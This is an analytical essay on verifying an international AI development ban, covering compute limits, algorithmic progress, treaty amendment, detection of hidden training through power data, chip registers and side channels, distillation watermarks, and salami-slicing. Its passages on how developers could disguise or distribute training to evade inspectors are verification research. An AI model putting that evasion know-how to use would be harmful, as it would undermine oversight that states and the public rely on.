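Under an international ban, developers would need approval before training a model with more than a set amount of computation, say 10²² FLOP, including the computation used to generate training data and RL attempts. Inspectors would have the right to test any model approved to exceed that amount, both during and after training, and the developer would have to show that the model was below the capability ceiling. The absolute limits on computation would still apply, since the tests might miss some capabilities.

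The ceiling would cover every new or modified model and agent system outside the regime, including those below the trigger. It couldn't sensibly cover existing, unmodified open-weight models, because the strongest might already exceed it, and anyone with a copy would be in violation as soon as it took effect.

The purpose clause would prohibit deliberate attempts to exceed the ceiling by any method. The accuser would have to prove that aim if the project stayed below the trigger, but a developer that exceeded the trigger without approval would have to prove it had no such aim. The table applies the rule to five projects.

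| Project outside the regime | Computation trigger | Capability ceiling | Purpose clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on a large open model, 10²³ FLOP | Approval needed | Tests during training | Applies if the developer hides the run |
| Student trained on 50 billion tokens of a teacher's output | Approval needed, because writing the tokens counts | Tests during training | Applies if the developer hides the run |
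| Fine-tune on 1,000 worked solutions, 10¹⁹ FLOP | Not reached | Tests only if someone raises a concern | Applies if the aim was to exceed the ceiling |
| 500 engineers building agents around an existing model | Possibly not reached | Applies to the whole system | Applies, with staff and plans as evidence |
| Hospital model that sorts letters | Not reached | Far below it | Permitted |

The third project is the hardest case. A small fine-tune leaves little evidence of its purpose, and inspectors would have no reason to test the model unless somebody told them about it. Even the developer might not know that the model exceeds the ceiling. The agreement should therefore let a developer who exceeds the ceiling by accident avoid punishment by securing the model and reporting it within a few days of finding out. Otherwise the developer's safest choice would be not to run the tests.

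The purpose clause should also restrain accusers, because a government could use it to harass a rival's ordinary software companies. Almost any AI firm has internal documents about making its products more capable. If a system is below the trigger, a government that suspects the developer's purpose should at first be able only to ask questions and request a test of the system. The parties would then need a test result or clear documentary evidence before they could declare a violation.

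## Keeping the limit current as methods improve

A fixed limit on training computation allows stronger models every year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. These improvements, called algorithmic progress, include better model designs, better training procedures and, in most estimates, better data.

In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation later neural networks needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies photographs. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Chips improving at the traditional rate would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period, and the two gains multiply.

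If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of *C* FLOP can do what would take

*C* × *g*ᵗ

FLOP with today's methods. The parties therefore need an estimate of *g*, and the available estimates disagree.

### Three measures of progress

Scher and colleagues use a threefold gain in computational efficiency per year, based on a 2024 analysis of how much computation language models need to reach a given accuracy in predicting text. The estimate covers pre-training and leaves out most of what reinforcement learning adds.

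*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, combines many benchmarks into one capability score and estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold each year. Benchmark scores reflect post-training as well as pre-training, which probably explains part of the difference. Distillation may explain some more, since a student model looks very efficient if the computation used to train its teacher isn't counted.

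Ho and colleagues also checked this more directly by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. The estimated savings ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but they consider the method quite unreliable. Converting short gaps into annual rates can give absurd results. If one model needs a fifth of the computation of another released a month earlier, the implied annual gain is 5¹², or about 244 million times.

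Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR found in November 2026 that OpenAI's pre-training loss had fallen seven times as fast since early that year as it had before. Loss also falls when a company trains on more computation, so this doesn't mean that methods are improving seven times faster. Converting loss into computation requires knowing how much loss falls for each tenfold increase in computation. If that were 0.1, the recent fall of 0.156 a year would be equivalent to a 36-fold annual increase in computation, with all causes of the fall combined. If it were 0.05, the equivalent increase would be 1,300-fold.

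The sudden change may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then put two years of research into use at once. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, only that other explanations have to beat it. This explanation fits Mowshowitz's observation that pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, only twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz also notes that the models changed how they split text into tokens, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

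Even if gw is right, a treaty would have to account for sudden jumps in progress. Scher and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that the pace of progress in Hernandez and Brown's study could also vary by about a factor of ten, depending on whether the target score is easy or difficult. Early models can reach an easy score with more computation alone, which makes better methods look less important. For a treaty, the abilities that matter are those near the dangerous level, so a difficult target is probably the relevant one.

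One reason to expect slower progress under a ban is that some methods help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company's new methods look about three times better when used to train a larger model, but only 2.5 times better at the previous year's scale. Developers held to 10²⁴ FLOP would miss some of these gains. Davidson thinks this effect requires only a small correction for companies that measure their progress every few months, so a drafter shouldn't rely on it to slow progress.

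### A 10²⁴ FLOP limit after three years

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that methods improve between threefold and 60-fold a year. The table shows how several rates would affect the MIRI draft's limit. The last column is based on the assumption that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available when the treaty starts, which gives the limit a hundredfold margin.

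| Annual gain | A 10²⁴ FLOP run after three years is worth | Limit that would keep capability constant | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 2 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1 years |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast for three whole years. But whether the margin survives the first three years depends on whether threefold or sixfold is closer to the truth, and nobody can say with confidence which is.

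Training also gets cheaper because chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, that would cut the cost of matching today's 10²⁴ FLOP run from $1.3 million to about $22,000 in three years.

The cap on unmonitored hardware loses its effect at the same rate. Sixteen H100s currently need about five years for a 10²⁴ FLOP run at 40% utilization. If methods improve threefold each year, the same hardware could match that run's result in 68 days after three years. At sixfold a year, it would need 8.5 days. To keep the original five years at the threefold rate, the parties would have to lower the cap below a single H100 after two and a half years. After four years, the cap would be a fifth of an H100, about the speed of Nvidia's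 RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card.

### Changing the number

The parties could write a declining limit into the treaty. If it started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell threefold each year, it would be 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 3.7 × 10²² after three. Developers could plan around these figures, and the parties wouldn't have to vote on each reduction.

A schedule for lowering the limit depends on an accurate forecast of how fast methods will improve. If methods actually improved sixfold a year, the strongest permitted model would still gain the equivalent of a doubling in computation every year. If a ban on research stopped progress, the limit would keep falling unnecessarily, and after two years it would prohibit a new model on the scale of GPT-3.

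The MIRI draft relies on its technical body instead. Under Article III, the body's Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of the clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

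The body would learn about new methods partly from the runs it supervises. Scher and colleagues expect the monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to keep it "(somewhat) up to date" with progress that happens despite the restrictions. If a newly approved model scored as well as an older one that used three times as much computation, the body would have grounds to lower the limit. It would learn much less about methods kept secret.

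The veto is a serious weakness. A government whose laboratories had just found a better method would gain the most from leaving the limit unchanged, and it could wait 30 days. Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement would be viable without both countries, and that requiring the consent of only a few states makes changes faster. Both points are fair, but neither prevents delay when one of the two countries wants it.

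The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how slowly a list can change even after an attack. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret during the 1970s and 1980s. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the programme in 1992, before the convention opened for signature, but the negotiators didn't put the agents on its schedules. In 2013 the convention's scientific advisers still said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

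In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the schedules, and Russia proposed further chemicals. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, changing the schedules for the first time. The additions took effect in June 2020.

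That was 27 months after the attack. Over the same period, the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall by a factor of 12 at the threefold rate and 56 at the sixfold rate. The delay was tolerable under the chemical convention because its general purpose criterion already prohibited using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. An AI agreement that relied only on numerical limits would have no such protection while those limits were being updated.

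One feature of the convention's amendment procedure is still worth copying. A single government can delay a technical change to the schedules but can't stop it alone. The change takes effect without a vote if the executive council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the full conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

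Washington and Beijing would probably insist on keeping their vetoes, but drafters could make a falling limit the default. For example, the limit could fall threefold every year unless the Executive Council agreed by consensus to hold it steady. A veto by either country would then keep the limit falling. An emergency cut could likewise stay in force until the council agreed to reverse it. Deadlock between the two governments would hurt hospitals and universities, so the technical body's power to grant exemptions would become more important.

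### Restricting better methods

The remaining option is to slow the progress itself. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability or dramatically reduce the computation needed;
- training spread across many sites, so that it could happen outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the limits;
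- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body classifies each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers may continue controlled work if they let the body review it. The parties must prevent prohibited work and may not fund, teach, publish or host it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

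If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, a limit with a hundredfold margin would last almost 18 years instead of about four.

But the words "significantly" and "dramatically" leave a large gap. A method that gets 10% more capability per operation is not dramatic, but if researchers found one every month and the gains multiplied, capability per operation would more than triple within a year. The clause needs to cover the combined effect of a laboratory's work, perhaps with a numerical limit on how much its training efficiency may improve in a year.

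Restricting research would place a considerable burden on science. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend top AI conferences, and many of them work on making training more efficient. The restrictions on chip manufacturing could have wider effects, because the factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. The drafters concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that capability comes from both computation and algorithms, so it can keep rising if only one is limited. Without research restrictions, governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

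Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The precedent also comes from a field that was mostly secret from the start, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for decades.

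The draft's list of approved techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP is a narrower measure. Developers can't use a new method in those runs until the technical body approves it, even if the method has been published. The list doesn't restrict most small-scale research, and it gives inspectors something definite to check.

The list doesn't apply to runs below 10²² FLOP. If methods improved sixfold each year, then after three years a 10²² FLOP run with the newest methods would be worth 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old ones, more than twice the amount the treaty bans. A developer could then do better with a small unreported run than with the largest permitted one. The parties would have to lower the reporting threshold along with the ban, or the list would encourage developers to use the best methods in runs that nobody inspects.

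Some people would rather publish new methods than suppress them. According to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A would make algorithmic advances public because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Sharing would stop any country from gaining a secret lead. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that these clusters are smaller than many people assumed. Another commenter in the same thread concludes that a pause under Plan A could not last as long. Publishing also makes it very difficult to change the policy later, because nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people have read.

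### What governments lose by waiting

An August 2026 paper by Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It sorts 15 developments by how easily governments could reverse them.

Barnett puts continued algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model in the worst category, "almost impossible" to reverse. Deleting such a model wouldn't solve the problem, because the strongest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a developer can't prove to a rival state that it has destroyed every copy. Barnett rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. Among the political obstacles, governments could overcome the influence of AI companies or another state's refusal to accept inspections, but would find it hard to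 undo a society's dependence on AI.

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and Barnett's employer wants a halt. The claim about algorithms still seems right, because a government that closes a data centre can't make people forget how to train a model efficiently. If negotiators start two years late, the initial limit must be 9 times lower to give the same protection at the threefold rate, and 36 times lower at the sixfold rate.

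Barnett also argues that no clear signal will show when it is too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what a new model will be able to do. A rough date is possible for one part of the problem. Suppose a frontier model in December 2026 takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and research continues unrestricted. A developer could then match it within the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by early 2031 at the threefold rate, or by mid-2029 at the sixfold rate.

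Barnett recommends acting before then on measures that don't require a halt. Governments could locate existing AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places. They could also require developers to report their models' capabilities, especially the ability to automate AI research, because restricting human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do their work.

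## What inspectors can detect for each kind of development

A limit restrains only developers who think someone might notice a breach. Inspectors have to find every group of chips large enough to matter, then find out what those chips are being used for. The table compares how much evidence each activity leaves. Its chip times either assume 40% utilization or are the developer's reported figures.

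| Activity | Chips and time in an example | Other traces | Chance that outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pre-training | 10²⁶ FLOP: 10,000 H100s for ten months | At least 10 MW of power, constant traffic between chips, huge datasets, many staff | Good |
| RL | 10²³ FLOP: 1,000 H100s for three days | Repeated parameter updates, purchases of practice tasks | Poor |
| Fine-tuning | s1: 16 H100s for 26 minutes | A few parameter updates, a small dataset | Almost none |
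| Distillation | 50 billion tokens: 16 H100s for eight weeks | Bulk queries to another company's model, a student that resembles its teacher | Fair if the teacher is a closed model |
| Heavy inference | One 100-million-token task on a 20-billion-parameter model: 16 H100s for 11 minutes | Token counts, if a company runs the model for the user | None on private chips |
| Scaffold building | Few chips, for months | Programmers, code, internal plans | Only through people |

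### Finding the chips

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW, nearly all of which turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a facility fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and that cooling towers on a building that size would look out of place in a satellite image. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

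The 10,000-chip figure is based on one study, in which an automatic classifier found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go undetected if its owner deliberately conceals it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make AI chips, only three produce the fast memory the chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, count the chips in every declared data centre, and install cameras to check that none leave.

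New chips could also help inspectors verify their location. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond of the server sending its message must come from less than 150 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the key, so it probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

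Chips sold before the register starts are the main problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced. If those chips were as fast as H100s, 1% of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in ten months.

### Training across many small sites

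Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips exchange updates after every step. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The sites exchange so little data this way that an ordinary internet connection is enough.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates distributed training runs on sites no faster than 16 H100s, the most computing power that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The last column of the table below shows how much computation a single, well-planned cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

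| Computation | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. That is true of the operation count, but the largest runs are less alarming once model quality is considered. The last column shows that a $3.8 billion distributed run would produce a model about as good as one trained in one place with a fifth of the computation. But near the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the simulation shows hardly any loss of quality.

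The simulation also extrapolates a long way. The largest real run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the MIRI limit. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters. Rahman expects RL and fine-tuning to be easier to distribute than pre-training.

Rahman also assumes that heat and electricity use won't reveal such small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect power monitoring to fail at 100 H100-equivalents, because millions of businesses use as much electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, disagrees with both. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes, whereas most businesses close at night. In a measured sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, fewer than 1% had a nearly constant load.

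Electricity companies have found sites this small before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites in British Columbia. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. The local utility compared the power leaving its substations with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%.

Chips are much harder to find if they share a meter with a large business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity for 16 H100s to go unnoticed among their other equipment, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. If *k* of *N* possible sites hold hidden chips and inspectors visit *n*, the chance of finding at least one is about

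1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 131 hidden sites, and inspectors would have to make about 2,650 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding one within two years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, and because fewer sites are harder to find, the same chance would require about 24,000 visits a year. A run at the MIRI limit would need two sites, which by the same formula would require about 91,000 visits a year, roughly three times the 30,000 or so that the US workplace safety agency makes.

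Large runs may need more sites than Parshall estimates, which would help inspectors. Under the MIRI draft's memory limit, Parshall estimates that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need 298 sites, while Rahman estimates 4,706. Parshall started from Rahman's simulator but assumed connections ten times faster and changed the penalty for distributing a run. If Rahman's count is right, 75 random inspections a year would be enough.

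The two views of power monitoring are easier to reconcile if we consider who is monitoring. Parshall assumes that a government is searching its own territory with meters it trusts, and excludes sites that generate their own power. Under an agreement between rivals, the suspected state may control the meters and would be unlikely to admit thousands of foreign inspectors. For comparison, the New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 on-site inspections a year each.

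### Telling training from inference

Inspectors who have located the chips still have to check what the chips are being used for. Training uses about three times as much computation as inference on the same text. Updating the parameters also changes a chip's power use in a recognisable way, because the chip spends most of that step moving data instead of calculating.

Several studies from 2026 used these differences to detect training.

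- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. Software on the chip can't falsify what such a probe records.
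- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but taught the detector only what the declared work looked like. It raised an alarm at anything else.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole facility. They looked for a rhythm of about one cycle per second, which appears because chips in a large run repeatedly stop calculating to exchange data.

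| Study | Tested on | Undisguised work | Deliberately disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 real runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy over all runs, disguised ones included | Found 43% to 87% with the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 real recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy | Found 48% to 88% with the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an added rule |
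| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of real recordings from one chip | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within 3 seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facilities | Found at least 96% of runs, with 1% false alarms | Found at least 87% of runs within a day |

Light fine-tuning mixed with ordinary inference was the hardest case to detect in both studies of real chips that identified one. Light fine-tuning changes few parameters, so its updates are brief.

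Disguising a training run also slows it, by 28% to 69% for the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested. In small-scale tests, the strategy that worked best against the facility meter required about two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model. A detector that misses some runs can therefore still protect a compute limit, because hiding a run takes more chips or more time.

Large runs are probably easier to recognise than these single-chip results suggest. On machines with up to eight chips, Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, partly because it could recognise the traffic between chips. But these studies did not include a real frontier-scale run, and Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters. The facility-meter results depend on how well the simulation matches a real data centre, where other equipment with a regular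 cycle could also set off the detector.

Each method depends on data that inspectors have to protect. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs chips whose readings the operator can't alter, and Kimpson's needs an accurate recording of the permitted work. If that recording is wrong, the detector can miss hidden training, so inspectors should supervise the recording and later test the detector with training they run themselves.

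If every chip produced one false alarm per 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, a facility with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would therefore have to combine the signals from many chips and treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely.

These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected. They thought it would be difficult to classify a well-resourced state's work from power use and similar measurements, and that most verification methods needed years of development. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about monitored facilities, because inspectors can have the chips switched off if they can't establish what the chips are doing. A shutdown would stop a violation, but it would also cut off every hospital and business that uses the facility. The new detectors make a shutdown less likely to be needed, though a state could disguise its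 work much more thoroughly than the researchers did in their tests.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have taken place given a recording of power use, whatever kind of work the chips were doing. The limit could be low enough to rule out a large run, but a small fine-tune would easily fall below it.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use

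None of the four detection studies lists RL among the kinds of training it tested. This gap is important because much of the computation in RL is inference. In the earlier example with eight attempts at each problem, writing the attempts takes 73% of the computation, and the chips that write them do the same work as chips that answer customers' questions. A developer can also use separate chips for writing and training, in which case the chips used for writing would never update a parameter.

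The training group still has to update the parameters and send the new version to the writing group. At 16 bits per parameter, the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 40 megabytes of text, so sending a complete new version takes about 5,000 times as much traffic as sending back the attempts. A company that serves customers loads a new version only occasionally, so frequent transfers of this size would be good evidence of RL. Light fine-tuning produces a weaker signal because it changes fewer parameters.

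Inspectors can use this difference to both detect and restrict RL. Slow cables can keep chips from training a large model together, and Scher and Thiergart suggest putting slow cables between groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group. As with distillation, a group of chips could still generate text that someone uses for training elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a more direct check. Devices on the network cables record random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips. The operator declares which programs it ran, as it would in a compute-allocation disclosure, and inspectors rerun some of them to see whether they produce the recorded output. If 1% of the work was undeclared and a check always identified undeclared work, checking 300 random samples would detect some of it 95% of the time.

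Scher and Thiergart call it a tall order to find a computer that both sides trust with the operator's models and its customers' data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would reduce what operators have to reveal at first. The device records only a short code for each piece of data entering or leaving the data centre, and inspectors can later check a replayed answer against the code. At the outer boundary, the device can help catch someone taking results out, but it can't directly detect hidden work inside.

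Even a perfect replay shows only that a particular model generated a particular text, not whether the text went to a customer or into a training dataset. To establish that, inspectors need the developer's data records, access to its training code, and people who can explain both.

### Recognising a distilled model

Distillation from a closed model can leave evidence with that model's owner, as the bulk queries behind the 2026 accusations did. It may also leave evidence in the student model.

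The clearest evidence comes from a watermark, a statistical pattern that the teacher's owner adds to the teacher's output. Suppose a secret key labels half of the possible tokens "green" at each point in a text, and the teacher is adjusted to produce green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on the text may learn a weaker version of this bias and produce green tokens 51% of the time. In 100,000 tokens, an unrelated model would produce about 50,000 green ones, give or take 160. The student would produce about 51,000, far too many to be chance.

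Researchers have observed this in small models. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that watermarks carried over reliably to students based on a 3-billion-parameter model, and that the students learned mathematics about as well from marked text as from unmarked text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a watermark carried over to an 8-billion-parameter student trained on about 20 million tokens. The watermark test flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than the intended 1%, so an inspector should always test comparison models too.

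*Watermark Basins* (2026) studies whether the owner of a teacher model can detect its watermark in a suspected student model by sending the student questions. Further training of the student, changes to the teacher's text, and questions on unrelated subjects all weaken detection, so a negative test can't rule out distillation. The test also requires the teacher's owner to have applied a watermark, which excludes most text generated with existing open-weight models.

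Without a watermark, inspectors have to judge how closely the student resembles the teacher. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that simply comparing two models' outputs isn't always reliable. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) trained two sets of comparison models, one on a teacher's reasoning and one only on correct answers, then measured which set a suspect resembled when it predicted the teacher's reasoning. The test identified every distilled suspect at a 2% significance level, but the study was preliminary and used one 7-billion-parameter teacher with 3-billion-parameter suspects. At that level, inspectors who tested 50 innocent models would expect to wrongly flag about one.

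*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that it is quite difficult to tell from a model alone whether it was distilled from another. The task is easier if inspectors also have an earlier version of the model and can look for what changed. Many current models are related through distillation, which makes it hard even to find clean examples for testing a detector.

An agreement could make these tests more useful by requiring developers to keep dated copies of their models and companies in the sanctioned regime to watermark their output. But a positive result would show only where a model learned something. Both a hospital's letter-sorting model and a dangerous hacking model could test positive, so inspectors would still need capability tests to tell them apart.

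### What only people and records can reveal

A 26-minute fine-tune, a long inference job on private chips and a better scaffold all leave little that an outsider could measure. Building a scaffold may look like any other software project, even to an inspector on site. The purpose of the work makes it a violation, and the evidence of that purpose is in plans, messages, test results and people's memories.

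Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of rules, and note that both have strong precedents. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares the inspectors' role to oversight of banks and nuclear power plants, where inspectors can question employees as well as examine equipment. Rahman cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation.

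These methods are weakest against states. Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private groups but low against states. Registers that verify chips' locations get a high rating against private groups and a medium one against states. Monitoring internet traffic gets a very low rating against both, because encryption hides what the sites are exchanging.

Barnett suggests tracking leading AI researchers and interviewing them regularly. There are few enough of them that a government would struggle to recruit many for a secret project without anyone noticing. Researchers could still move to a country that refuses to cooperate, or work in a classified programme that inspectors can't enter. The approach also seems less useful for scaffolds, which any team of good programmers can build.

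The next table gives the smallest activity that each method could plausibly notice under favourable conditions.

| Method | Smallest activity it could notice | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | About 10,000 H100-equivalents in one place | No deliberate concealment |
| Electricity data | 16 H100s on their own meter | Trusted meters and a cooperative utility |
| Chip register | One missing chip | The chip was registered |
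| Meter on a facility | A training run that uses most of the facility's power | The simulations hold in practice |
| Probe on a chip | One parameter update in a 5-second recording | Physical access to the chip |
| Re-running samples | 1% of the work, with 300 samples | A computer both sides trust |
| Records of queries | About 150,000 exchanges, the smallest share in Anthropic's accusations | A closed teacher that keeps records |
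| Watermark test | A student trained on about 20 million tokens | A watermarked teacher |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any project that someone reports | Protection for the person who reports it |

An agreement can still ban activities that nobody can see from outside, but the ban then depends on declarations, access to facilities and human sources, and the agreement has to provide for all three. For RL and distillation, developers should declare the base model, the source of the training text and the purpose of the run, and keep the records for several years. Inspectors need the right to compare those records with the chips' activity and to interview staff without a manager present.

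The agreement should also make a false or missing declaration a separate violation. If an employee reports a secret fine-tuning project and inspectors find the modified model, they may never prove how much computation the fine-tuning used, but they can prove that the developer didn't declare it. For projects too small to declare, such as s1, the parties would have to accept that they will learn about most of them only if someone tells them.

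## Small steps that add up to a violation

A fine-tune too small to declare may do little harm, but one developer can carry out many of them. Salami-slicing means breaking a rule through a series of steps, each too small or ambiguous to provoke a response. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s of getting rivals to cut off ever larger pieces of their own party.

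In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling explains the method with a child whose parents forbid it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in the water, which isn't quite going in. Then it stands up, wades without going any deeper, and later goes a little deeper. No step is a clear enough change for the parents to punish, and before long they are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

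Schelling thinks most commitments can be worn down like this because nobody can define them in every detail. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A rival can exploit that tolerance by trespassing slightly, calling it an accident if anyone objects, and treating it as a precedent if nobody does.

Political scientists call such a step a fait accompli. One side changes the situation without asking, and the other must either accept the change or take on the effort and risk of reversing it. Maass cites political scientist Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by threats.

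### Why each step goes unanswered

Maass models the decision of the state that has just lost something. It should accept the step if

*r* > *v* × (*i* + *x*),

where *r* is the cost of retaliating, *v* the chance that retaliation reverses the step, *i* the loss from this step, and *x* the loss it expects from later ones.

Suppose each step does the victim 1 unit of harm, and imposing sanctions would do it 10 units of harm with a 50% chance of working. Sanctions against a single step would prevent only 0.5 units of harm on average, so the victim accepts the step. If it expects 29 more steps to follow, sanctions would prevent 15 units on average and are worth imposing. The offender therefore has a strong reason to make each step look like the final one, for example by giving it a respectable purpose.

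A vague rule makes a response even less likely. Suppose the victim expects all 30 steps but sees a 30% chance that they break the rule. If sanctions bring a benefit only when there is a real violation, their expected benefit falls from 15 units to 4.5, and the victim accepts steps it would have punished under a clear rule. Its allies will also be slower to join in, which makes acting harder.

For the offender, a step pays if

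gain > chance of detection × chance of a response × penalty.

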